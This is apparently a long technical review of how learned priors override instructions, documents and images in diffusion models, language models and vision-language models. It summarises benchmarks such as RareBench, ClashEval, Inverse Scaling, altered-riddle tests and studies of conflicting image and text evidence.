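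To test the method, the researchers wrote RareBench, a set of 320 prompts such as "a banana-shaped apple" and "a yawning crab", and had both GPT-4o and people score the images out of 100. Averaged over the eight categories, GPT-4o's scores rose from 61.5 for plain Stable Diffusion 3 to 75.7 with the method. People's scores rose from 67.0 to 73.7, less than half as much. For unusual properties such as hair on a frog, GPT-4o's scores rose by 40 points and people's by 19.

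Rewording the prompt also helped with some types of request. When GPT-4o paraphrased the requests to make them easier to draw, scores for unusual actions rose from 71.9 to 85.6, a larger gain than with Rare-to-Frequent. But scores for unusual shapes fell from 76.3 to 65.6.

Lee and colleagues tested irrelevant helper prompts for comparison. On the five single-object categories, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 63.1 alone and 80.6 with the helper prompts that GPT-4o chose for Rare-to-Frequent. With arbitrary helpers it averaged 68.0, so over a quarter of the gain didn't depend on choosing a related concept. Replacing the noun with "object", so that "a hairy frog" became "a hairy object", raised the average to 81.6. The helpers may work mainly by keeping the word "frog" out of the prompt for part of sampling, rather than by supplying a common combination. If so, the noun's usual associations are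 part of the problem after all. Lei and colleagues gained much less on CF-World by replacing nouns with descriptions, but they kept the replacements throughout sampling and used prompts about altered natural laws.

Newer models need less of this help. In *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang et al., 2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 75.9 on RareBench unaided, about the same as its predecessor with Rare-to-Frequent. Adding Rare-to-Frequent raised the newer model's score to 81.7, a gain of 6 points, compared with 14 for its predecessor. The paper's own method reached 84.7. It compares the image as it forms with reference pictures of the object and the attribute, and uses those pictures to strengthen whichever is fading and suppress the other. In a study, 52 participants chose its images over those of FLUX, another open model, 74.5% of the time.

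### Subtracting the ordinary nouns

The method of Jiang and colleagues, CI-Diff, reduces the prompt to its nouns, so "a hairy frog" becomes "a frog". It keeps ordinary guidance and adds a term:

s · [ε(x_t, p) − ε(x_t, n)]

Here n is the prompt with only the nouns, and s is the strength of the correction. The frog is preserved better than with a negative prompt because the ordinary guidance stays in place.

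The beach odds show why this could work better than raising the guidance scale. The unprompted prediction may be too crude to contain the prior, whereas a prompt for "a beach with waves" elicits the model's default directly. If the odds against snow are 1000 to 1 for that prompt and 20 to 1 for the full prompt, each unit of s would divide the odds against snow by 50, provided the sampler followed the tilted density.

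CI-Diff raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's average RareBench score from 79.1 to 88.4, as judged by Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model. Ten volunteers rated images for five prompts per category, and their scores averaged 78.1 without CI-Diff and 90.9 with it. Part of the improvement comes from an outline of the ordinary object, which CI-Diff feeds to the model for most of sampling to keep the shape from distorting. In the four categories where the researchers tested the subtraction without the outline, the subtraction alone produced about three quarters of the gain.

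Subtracting the matching nouns worked best, but subtracting even an irrelevant prompt such as "a car" gave better results than Stable Diffusion 3.5 alone. A car has no default that could compete with a hairy frog, so cancelling a default can't explain that part of the improvement. Too much subtraction damages the image, as when a hairy octopus lost its shape at a strength of 9.

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the claim that subtracting the noun prediction makes unusual attributes more visible. They make a stronger claim, that the method is causal inference that blocks the model's "common knowledge bias" and leaves only the direct effect of the prompt, but their formula doesn't support it. Their expression for the direct effect of one prompt is identical to ordinary guidance, so if it blocked the bias, ordinary guidance would too.

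Their results also show how much a score depends on the judge. When they tested Rare-to-Frequent on Stable Diffusion 3, the average score from Qwen2.5-VL rose by only 1.5 points, from 73.6 to 75.1, whereas the score from GPT-4o had risen by 14 points. Their volunteers put the gain at 3.6 points.

### Where the prior acts

Another method addresses prompts such as "a cat and a dog", where one animal may be faint or missing in the image. *Steer Away from Mode Collisions* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because some likely images for the whole prompt are also likely images for "a cat" alone. Its sampler therefore divides the probability of an image under the full prompt by its probability under each concept separately, which penalizes images that one animal dominates.

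The four methods place the problem differently:

| Method | What it does | When it acts | Assumed source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and Zwicker | Removes guidance towards the common scene | 20% to 80% of the way through sampling | The common scene draws the video away from the request |
| Park and colleagues | Alternates with a prompt that keeps the attribute but changes the noun | From the start, for 10% to 80% of steps | The model is unsure what the rare combination looks like |
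| Jiang and colleagues | Subtracts the prediction for the nouns | Every step | Nouns bring their usual attributes with them |
| Dutta and colleagues | Steers away from images that one concept dominates | First 20% of steps | One requested concept crowds out another |

These periods don't establish when the prior takes effect. Dutta and colleagues found little further benefit from correcting beyond roughly the first quarter of sampling. When Kang and Zwicker applied DCR at full strength from the start, the collapse rate was 36% instead of 31%, because the early correction disrupted the layout of the scene. A method may therefore work best at the stage where it does the least harm, even if the default takes over at a different stage.

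The problem might also begin before any image forms. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (Kang et al., 2025) reports that rare content emerges when the numbers representing the prompt's words are spread further apart before the network mixes them with the image. This suggests that the network has the information in the prompt but underuses it, which would be a failure of evidence.

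The starting noise matters too. In *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2024), Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues obtained correct images of rare concepts by using a few reference pictures to choose suitable noise. Park and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used a single random seed, 42, throughout, so we can't tell from their RareBench scores how often a failed request would succeed with different starting noise.

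## Language models given text that contradicts what they learned

A language model's prior is easier to measure than an image generator's. A researcher can ask a factual question with no supporting text, record the answer and its probability, and then ask again with text that points to a different answer. Whether keeping the prior is an error depends on the kind of text. If a document contradicts a fact the model learned, the document may be wrong, so the model may be right to keep its prior. But if a user explicitly asks for a departure from a familiar pattern, such as a new ending for a famous quotation, returning the familiar version is an error.

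### Documents with altered facts

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a setup known as retrieval-augmented generation. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what models do when such a document contradicts what they learned. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, and each comes with a document that contains the answer. The researchers altered that answer by varying amounts. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to a century, and replaced names and places with variants that ranged from slight to comical.

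Six models answered each question with and without the document. The cases of interest are those where only one source was right:

| Model | Adopted the document's wrong answer when its own was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
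| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

Only the last column counts prior overrides, and they were rare. The opposite failure, in which a model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in the document, was far more common. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because a model whose unaided answer was wrong had often learned little about the subject. GPT-4o got only 9% of the news questions right without the document, and the average token probability of its answers to them was 0.47, compared with 0.68 across all domains. The correct documents also contained no absurd values, unlike many of the altered ones.

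Wu and colleagues measured prior strength by the probability of the model's unaided answer, which they could obtain for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 because these models give access to token probabilities. In all six domains, the more probable the unaided answer, the less often the model followed the document. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so as the probability of the unaided answer rises from 0 to 1, the predicted rate of following the document falls by 10 to 45 percentage points.

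All the models also followed documents less often as the altered values became more extreme. Without a document, GPT-4o answered that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when the document gave that value, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. For the same size of error, Claude Opus followed wrong documents about 30% less than GPT-4o did.

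These two findings concern different terms of the odds form. The prior odds are P(U)/P(R), where U is now the remembered answer and R is the document's answer. Token probability measures only P(U). An absurd value lowers P(R), which raises the odds against the document even if the model's confidence in its own answer stays the same. An absurd value may also weaken the evidence, since a document that gives a dose of 300 mg is more likely to contain a mistake.

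The odds form predicts a curve that a straight line only roughly approximates. Suppose the document has an evidence ratio of 50, and the model assigns all its probability to either the remembered answer or the document's answer. The model should then follow the document 98% of the time when the remembered answer has a probability of 0.5, 85% of the time at 0.9 and 34% at 0.99. Most of the change happens close to certainty, but Wu and colleagues sorted the probabilities into ten equal bins, so the steepest part of the curve would fall inside the last bin. They also averaged the token probabilities in each answer. An answer of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, therefore scores 0.8, although the model would produce the whole answer only about half the time.

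The slope also depends on the prompt. GPT-4 followed the document more often, and its confidence made less difference, when a strict prompt told it to rely only on the document. A loose prompt, which invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement, made it follow the document less often and made the slope steeper.

Token probabilities can help a system choose between the answers a model gives with and without a document. Wu and colleagues collected both answers from each model, ranked each answer's probability against others of the same kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but the share of all cases in which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2% to 8.5%. This method needs the model's answer to the full prompt, so it corrects a failure after the fact instead of predicting it.

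### Measuring how far a text can move an answer

Wu and colleagues looked at a model's single preferred answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures that use the probabilities of all possible answers. The persuasion score describes how far a particular context c, meaning the text before the question, shifts those probabilities:

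ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a|c, q) · log [p(a|c, q) / p(a|q)]

Here q is a question about a particular person, place or thing, the sum runs over every possible answer a, and p(a|q) is the probability of an answer averaged over contexts. The score is 0 for a text that leaves the probabilities at their average. The susceptibility score belongs to the question and is the average persuasion score over contexts:

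χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

Suppose two contexts are equally common, one naming Ljubljana as the capital of Slovenia and the other naming Oz. If a model gives the context's answer 90% of the time in both cases, the question's susceptibility is 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the model instead answers Ljubljana 99% of the time after the first context and 90% of the time after the second, and Oz the rest of the time, the susceptibility is 0.02.

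A low score can mean that the model has a strong prior or that it makes poor use of the text in its prompt. Stocker and Simoncelli faced the same ambiguity with speed judgments.

Du and colleagues calculated the scores for 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language. For each, they used 50 real names and 50 invented by GPT-4. They tested six versions of Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. In the version with 6.9 billion parameters, susceptibility was significantly lower for real names than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the question was open, and in 61 when it was yes-or-no. The difference generally grew with model size, and there was none in the smallest version.

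Because the training text is public, the researchers could also check whether frequency predicts susceptibility, by counting how often each name appeared within 50 words of its answer. The correlation was −0.23, so the counts explain only about 5% of the variation in rank. Very common facts were seldom easy to change, but rare ones could be easy or hard. A high count is therefore more informative than a low one, though neither predicts susceptibility well for an individual question.

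### When the task decides which answer is right

Repeating a false claim from a document is a mistake if the user wanted the truth, but not if the user wanted a summary. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, therefore kept the facts the same and changed the task. They first found claims that a model endorsed consistently across several wordings while rejecting the alternative. For each claim, they prepared a passage that agreed with it and two that contradicted it, one plausibly and one implausibly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact, the plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the implausible one to a dance party.

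Contradictions made little difference when the task was to copy the sentence that answered the question. When the prompt instructed the models to answer from the passage alone, all six scored lower if the passage contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the test, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on agreeing ones. Prior override is a likely cause, because the instruction was clear about which source to use and the copying task showed that models could find the relevant sentence. But each question had four answer options, so a wrong answer was not necessarily the one the model had learned.

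When GPT-5.2 instead had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89% with an agreeing passage, 34% with a plausible contradiction and 72% with an implausible one. It therefore relied too much on memory when it had to follow the passage, and too little when it had to ignore the passage. No single measure of how strongly GPT-5.2 favours its prior could predict both results.

Repeating the passage several times improved scores on the passage-only task and did little harm to scores on the memory-only task. Adding an explanation of why the passage was right also improved passage-only scores but did more harm to memory-only scores. Repetition adds no new information, so a careful reader would give it no extra weight. Its effect is similar to that of guidance in a diffusion model, which counts the same evidence more than once.

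Sun and colleagues also found the problem in models that grade other models' answers. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and a human annotator was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between human annotators. In one case, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the reference because the answer repeated the passage's bad medical advice. GPT-4o also judged results in several of the image and video experiments, where its learned priors could have had a similar effect on the scores.

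How much weight a model gives a claim also depends on the claim's source. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) tested 27 models from three families and found that most gave more weight to a document's claims than to a user's. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened this preference. Most of the models could not reliably tell helpful from harmful information. Earlier, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* found that models readily accepted a coherent text that contradicted them, but tended to keep their own answer if part of the evidence supported it.

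*MemoReason* (2026) provides stronger evidence about current models. It tested reasoning about documents whose real names and figures had been replaced with fictitious ones. When the replacements changed the right answer, all nine models did significantly worse than on the original documents. When the answer stayed the same, only three did, and the changes in score ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 1.5. Unfamiliar names alone therefore explain little of the decline. Memory of the original answer probably matters more. It may pull the model towards the old answer, which would be an override, or it may simply have helped on the original documents by supplying answers that the model would otherwise have missed. Counting how many wrong answers match the original document would distinguish these two explanations.

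### Requests to depart from a familiar pattern

A cipher message has only one correct decoding, so the model should clearly rely on the text it is given, not on its prior. McCoy and colleagues used messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, most often 13. GPT-4 decoded probable sentences far more accurately than improbable ones, which shows the influence of the prior but not what the model wrote when it was wrong.

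In a more targeted test, researchers changed one word in ordinary sentences to a similar but unlikely one, creating phrases such as "a bridge of their owl" and "collaborate with otters". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the usual sentence, with "own" or "others", more often than they decoded the actual one. These errors count as overrides in the strict sense because the researchers had predicted a specific wrong answer for each sentence.

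With a rarer cipher, which moved each letter ten places, GPT-4's output was often unrelated to the message. Sometimes it was a well-known saying, and once it was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule predicts this when a model has barely learned a task, because the evidence ratio is then close to 1.

Accuracy depends on how common the task is, as well as how common the output is. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% of the time in reverse order. In a large collection of web text, phrases naming alphabetical order are about 150 times more common than phrases naming the reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order have similar frequencies, and GPT-4 was right 82% and 80% of the time. These results are a good test of whether frequency predicts accuracy, but they are not a clear case of a prior overriding an instruction. In the researchers'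 example of a failed reverse sort, GPT-4 put the words in nearly the right reverse order, which suggests that it was following the instruction, but less reliably.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks and attributes four of them to strong priors. Memo Trap asks the model to end a familiar quotation with an unusual word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". Resisting Correction asks for an exact copy of a sentence that contains a small error. Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. The fourth task tests whether a model obeys a command hidden in text that it should only copy. A model that fails this task gives the new text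 too much weight, so the failure is not a case of a prior overriding an instruction.

In the three other tasks, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the requested answer and the usual one, so guessing would score 50%. In a sample of each task, people agreed with the intended answers every time. On Memo Trap, almost every family of models got steadily worse as model size increased. The two exceptions, the open OPT family and Google's PaLM, still started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than any version of GPT-3. Larger models memorize the quotation better, which strengthens the prior, and their ability to use the instruction evidently had not improved fast enough to compensate.

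Training models to follow instructions did not solve the problem. On Resisting Correction, performance fell more steeply with size in two model families trained this way than in families without such training. A helpful assistant should usually correct a typo, so the training may have strengthened a habit of correcting errors, which is wrong for this task.

### Whether larger and reasoning models do better

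*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 prize tasks declined with model size but improved again in sufficiently large models. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend on every task became U-shaped or flat. A worked example makes the instruction clearer without changing what the model learned in training, so this result supports the view that weak evidence was part of the problem. But the later result for GPT-4 on Memo Trap shows that a more capable model does not necessarily recover.

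Results for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering, are similarly mixed. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the earlier tasks with o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. It handled rare versions of tasks, such as forming acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, about as well as common ones. The gap between rare and common versions reappeared when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter. On the ciphers, its accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable.

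These figures are much better than GPT-4's 13% and 51%, but the influence of the prior did not clearly shrink. The odds of a correct answer were about 7 times higher for probable sentences than for improbable ones in GPT-4, and about 13 times higher in o1-preview, if the ends of the two ranges are comparable. Measured by odds, reasoning raised accuracy for both kinds of sentence, as stronger evidence would, but did not reduce the advantage of probable ones.

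Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, argue that reasoning can make models worse at following text that contradicts what they learned. They altered 84 competition maths problems and wrote 80 variants of well-known puzzles. In one variant, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model noticed this condition but reinterpreted it as temporary infertility, and answered with the Fibonacci sequence, which is correct for the classic version. Another variant included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which a model dismissed as a typo.

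The researchers separated this from careless reading by scoring only attempts whose early reasoning showed that the model had understood the altered condition. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 49%, against 59% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the ordinary model paired with it. On a second set the scores were 48% and 56%. These differences are about the size of the margins of error, and the AIME set has only 34 problems. When all attempts were counted, the AIME gap was 3 points. The results are weak evidence that training for reasoning does harm, but they show no sign that it helped.

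Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to fall back on a familiar solution. Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with solutions to the original and the altered problem. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then fell sharply. In attempts that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on.

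*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of altered puzzles, tested nine models without extended reasoning on 30 familiar riddles and 30 versions with the trick removed. In one familiar riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so ordinary counting is enough. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 85% on the familiar riddles and 51% on the altered ones. A group of 100 adults showed the reverse pattern, averaging 51% on the familiar riddles and 81% on the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

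The altered riddles don't include an instruction to take them literally, and many keep the question "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick. But people did well with the same wording, so it can't fully explain the models' errors.

Fascendini and colleagues also measured the prior separately from the failures, by giving each model the first 40% of each real riddle and checking how closely it could reproduce the rest. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more accurate it was on that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less accurate it was on the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). An odds ratio of 0.76 would lower an accuracy of 51% to about 44%. Memorization therefore helps predict which altered riddles a model will get wrong, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

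Newer models were not consistently better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop between real and altered riddles and usually recognized that no trick was needed. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the largest drops, but so did Claude Opus 4.6, which is about as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles. Testing the same models on the same riddles with extended reasoning would show whether it helps them notice the change or gives them more time to dismiss it.

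## Models that answer questions about images that defy expectation

The experiments with documents and riddles mostly compared one clear text with another, so they show little about what happens as evidence gradually weakens. This is easier to study with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A researcher can blur a picture slightly or heavily, or withhold it to see what the model answers without it. Experiments on these models can therefore vary the prior and the evidence separately, as perception experiments do.

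In these cases, the learned prior conflicts with an image rather than an instruction. For example, a user asks an ordinary question about how many legs a bird has, and the model answers "two" even though the picture shows three. As in human perception, relying on the prior may be sensible when the picture is blurred. The results apply to generators only if both kinds of model balance prior and evidence in a similar way.

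### Three-legged birds and altered logos

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models pictures of familiar things with one feature changed. The pictures included 91 animals with an extra leg, and altered logos, flags and chessboards. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, correctly answered every question about a set of unmodified pictures, but their average accuracy on the altered set was 17%. Their accuracy was about 1% for three-legged birds, 2.5% for five-legged mammals, 0.4% for car logos and 18% for shoe logos.

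Most of these errors were overrides in the strict sense, since 76% of all the models' answers matched the usual answer that the researchers had written down for each question in advance. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, while adding the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas" on a shoe with four stripes, lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Some expectations came from the image itself rather than from training. When one cell in a grid broke a regular pattern in the number of shapes per cell, the models often gave the number that would have fitted the pattern.

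Newer models score much higher on this test. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* reports 42.8% for GPT-5.4, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.6% for the April 2026 version of the company's own Seed2.0 Lite. The larger Seed2.0 Pro scored 77.4%, which the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes as state of the art.

Training can improve a model's score on some subjects without removing the general problem. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen2.5-VL models got none of the altered animals right, although they counted legs almost perfectly on an unbiased version of the task. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, they scored 22% to 35% on the altered animals. Their gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

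The failure remains common in a test with new pictures. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, each with one ordinary image and one showing an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four answers with extended reasoning turned off. They averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models chose the usual count in about 77% of their errors on altered images.

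The models gave the usual count 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed something, such as one of a dog's legs, but only 22% to 36% of the time when it added something. A missing leg may be weaker evidence than an extra one because it leaves nothing to see. Accuracy was also 69% when the right answer was two but only 20% when it was seven or more, so part of the problem is that models count large numbers poorly.

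Alzahrani and colleagues found several ways to reduce the errors slightly. Warning the models that some images were altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points. Blurring everything except the parts to count raised it by the same amount. In four models that could reason before answering, reasoning added 3.8 points. Replacing a name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising the animal in the picture is enough to trigger the usual answer.

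### When a passage and an image disagree

Altered images show that overrides happen, but not how a model balances its prior against the image. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tested a formula for that balance in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They assembled 2,765 questions, each pairing a passage that supports one answer with an image that supports another. For example, a passage might describe a grey sky while the photograph shows a blue one. Neither answer counts as correct, because the aim is only to predict which one the model favors.

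The researchers weakened each source in six steps. They blurred the image with increasing strength, and they replaced between none and all of the words in the passage with random ones. Combining the two gives 36 versions of every question. For each version they recorded s, the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's answer, and modelled it as

s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

Here π₀ is the prior, the log-odds when the model receives only the question. To find the text evidence e_T, the researchers gave the model the question and passage but no image, then subtracted π₀ from the resulting log-odds. They found the image evidence e_V the same way, using the image instead of the passage. The weights β_T and β_V set how much each source counts when both are present. If both weights are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule for two independent pieces of evidence.

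Suppose a model's prior slightly favors blue skies, so that π₀ is −1. The log-odds are 3 with the passage alone and −4 with the image alone, so the text evidence is 4 and the image evidence is −3. With weights of 1, the total is 0 and the two answers are equally probable. With a weight of 0.6 on text and 0.9 on the image, the total is −1.3, and the model gives the passage's answer a probability of 21%. If blur weakens the image evidence to −1, the total with the same weights rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%.

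Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on the 11 versions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the log-odds for new questions in the 25 versions in which both were. The test was therefore whether effects measured one at a time add up when they occur together. The table gives R², the share of the variation in log-odds that each rule accounts for:

| Model | Follow whichever source is more decisive alone | Add the evidence with weights of 1 | Add the evidence with fitted weights |
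|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The first rule did worst for every model, which suggests that models blend the two sources instead of switching between them. Letting the effect of one source depend on the strength of the other improved R² by at most 0.001, so simple addition is enough. Bayes' rule gives the prior a weight of 1. When the researchers let this weight vary, the best value was close to 1 for three of the four models. It was between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5, so that model relied on its prior less than the rule implies.

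The weights also worked for other kinds of damage. In a second experiment, the researchers blacked out parts of the image and made the passage less relevant but still fluent. They remeasured the evidence but kept the old weights, and R² stayed within 0.021 of the value from newly fitted weights.

Separating the strength of the evidence from the weight a model gives it helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether these models favour text or images. With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, probably because a passage states its answer while an image needs interpreting. On RealworldQA, a set of questions about real scenes, Qwen3.5 gave text only about two thirds as much weight as images, but the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong. Text therefore contributed nearly twice as much as images overall, and the model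 tended to follow the passage. Someone who saw only its answers might wrongly conclude that it gives text more weight than images.

The experiment is a weaker test of prior override than its Bayesian formula might suggest. Barua and colleagues varied the passage and the image widely but did not manipulate the prior, a limitation they acknowledge. They mostly predicted how models resolve conflicts between two pieces of evidence. They also scored pairs of prepared answers instead of counting the answers models wrote freely, although the scores agreed well with the models' choices after reasoning.

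### Whether models combine evidence well

Those results can't show whether a model's weights are good, because neither answer was correct. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) used tasks with known answers. In its benchmark, BayesBench, models estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks present the information as text, an image or both.

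Ma and colleagues compared nine models with the weighting rule that Ernst and Banks had tested for sight and touch. They measured how much each model's answers varied when it was given only text and when it was given only images, calculated the ideal mixture of the two, and compared that mixture's error with the model's error when it was given both.

Accurate models did not always combine the text and image well. GPT-5 Mini was nearly perfect on the path task with text alone, so it should have almost ignored the less reliable image, but it gave the image too much weight. Llama-4 Maverick had smaller errors than the ideal weighted average, which is possible because that average is only the best linear combination. A more flexible statistical model reproduced Maverick's combined answers better than any linear model did.

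The benchmark also tests whether a model relies more on its prior when it should. The prior here is the typical size of the quantities in a session, which the model can learn from earlier trials, rather than a fact from training. The models' estimates drifted towards the middle of the range, as people's do. The researchers then blurred the images, extended the history of earlier trials or described the data as noisy, and checked whether the prior's fitted weight rose. More accurate models generally changed in the expected direction more often.

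That measure is lenient because it records only the direction of each change and counts a change of zero as a success. In one condition, the prompt also told the model to behave like a Bayesian observer, so a shift towards the prior might show that the model was following instructions rather than handling uncertainty well. The clearest result on the prior comes from a condition in which the prompt gave a misleading range for past values. The models' errors increased, so their estimates evidently moved towards the values that range implied.

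### An image against the model's own expectation

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested what happens when an image conflicts with what a model expects before seeing it, a question Barua and colleagues had left open. Each item pairs an image with an unfinished statement that has two possible completions. In one image, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, where most people would expect a parrot. The researchers counted the completion the model scored higher as its decision.

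Each model was given the statement without an image to measure its prior. An item counted for a model only if the model favored the usual answer without the image, which left 391 to 425 items in the main set for each of eleven open models. With clear images, the models followed the image on 64% to 82% of these items and their priors on the rest.

The researchers then added blur or noise in graded amounts and fitted

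log-odds that the model follows the image = a · log τ − b · π + c

where τ is the clarity of the image, calculated from the amount of blur or noise, and π is the strength of the prior, calculated from the run without an image. The constants a and b set how much clarity and prior strength matter. Both were reliably above zero for ten of the eleven models. The exception was Gemma-3, for which the effect of the prior was too uncertain to establish in the main analysis. Twelve further models and versions showed the same two effects.

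Image clarity and prior strength had additive effects on the log-odds of following the image, with no detectable interaction. The researchers blurred images at a fixed input size for seven models, and the strongest blur made the models follow the image 20 to 48 points less often, whether the prior was weak, moderate or strong. In three models, they also changed the prior directly by adding words before the statement to make the usual answer more or less likely. The models' decisions shifted as predicted, so the prior was a cause of the overrides.

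The effect of blur is easy to miss because three of the models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels across before processing it, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures, clarity seemed to have almost no effect on these models. Its weight rose from near zero to about 0.3 when they applied the blur after shrinking the pictures.

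Most of the image's influence came from the unexpected object. Blurring only the eagle, or the unexpected object in other pictures, lowered the log-odds of the answer that matched the image by 0.59 to 1.91 on average, dividing the odds by 1.8 to 6.8. Removing the colour from an area of the same size elsewhere lowered the log-odds by at most 0.13. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, restoring only the object raised the rate at which the models followed the image by 10 to 35 percentage points.

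Making an already clear object easier to see did not help. Enlarging it did not raise the log-odds in the three models tested. Sharpening it or raising its contrast did not make any of nine models follow the image reliably more often. Cropping the picture to the object made eight of the nine follow the image less often, because it corrected some overrides but made a larger number of right answers wrong.

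These results come mainly from images that people designed to look strange. On yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs, three models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. But that answer mostly reflected a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" rather than knowledge about the object. Removing the object's colour also affected the decision about as much as removing the colour from everything else. The findings about the unexpected object may therefore apply only when the prior concerns the object itself.

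### Why one forecast works and the other barely does

Clarity and prior strength have reliable effects on average, but they are weak predictors of how a model will respond to an individual image. Together they explain 3% to 10% of the held-out deviance, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from what happened on new items. If a model follows the image 75% of the time, a forecaster who said 75% for every item would give the actual outcome a typical probability (geometric mean) of 0.57. A 10% reduction in deviance would raise that to 0.60.

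The forecast's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.71. Given a randomly chosen override and a randomly chosen case in which the model followed the image, the forecast would rank the override as riskier 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to find groups of images with a somewhat higher failure rate. Vankadaru and DuTell say the forecast does not predict single decisions, although they also suggest that a deployed system could flag the queries most at risk.

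Barua and colleagues predicted far more with a similar formula because they also measured each item's evidence separately. The model's answer to a photograph or passage alone would show whether the photograph was hard to interpret or the passage was unconvincing. Vankadaru and DuTell's clarity term is only the amount of blur or noise, which is the same for every picture at a given setting, so an eagle that fills half the frame gets the same value as one that is barely visible. The term doesn't vary among undamaged images, so the forecast for them depends entirely on the prior.

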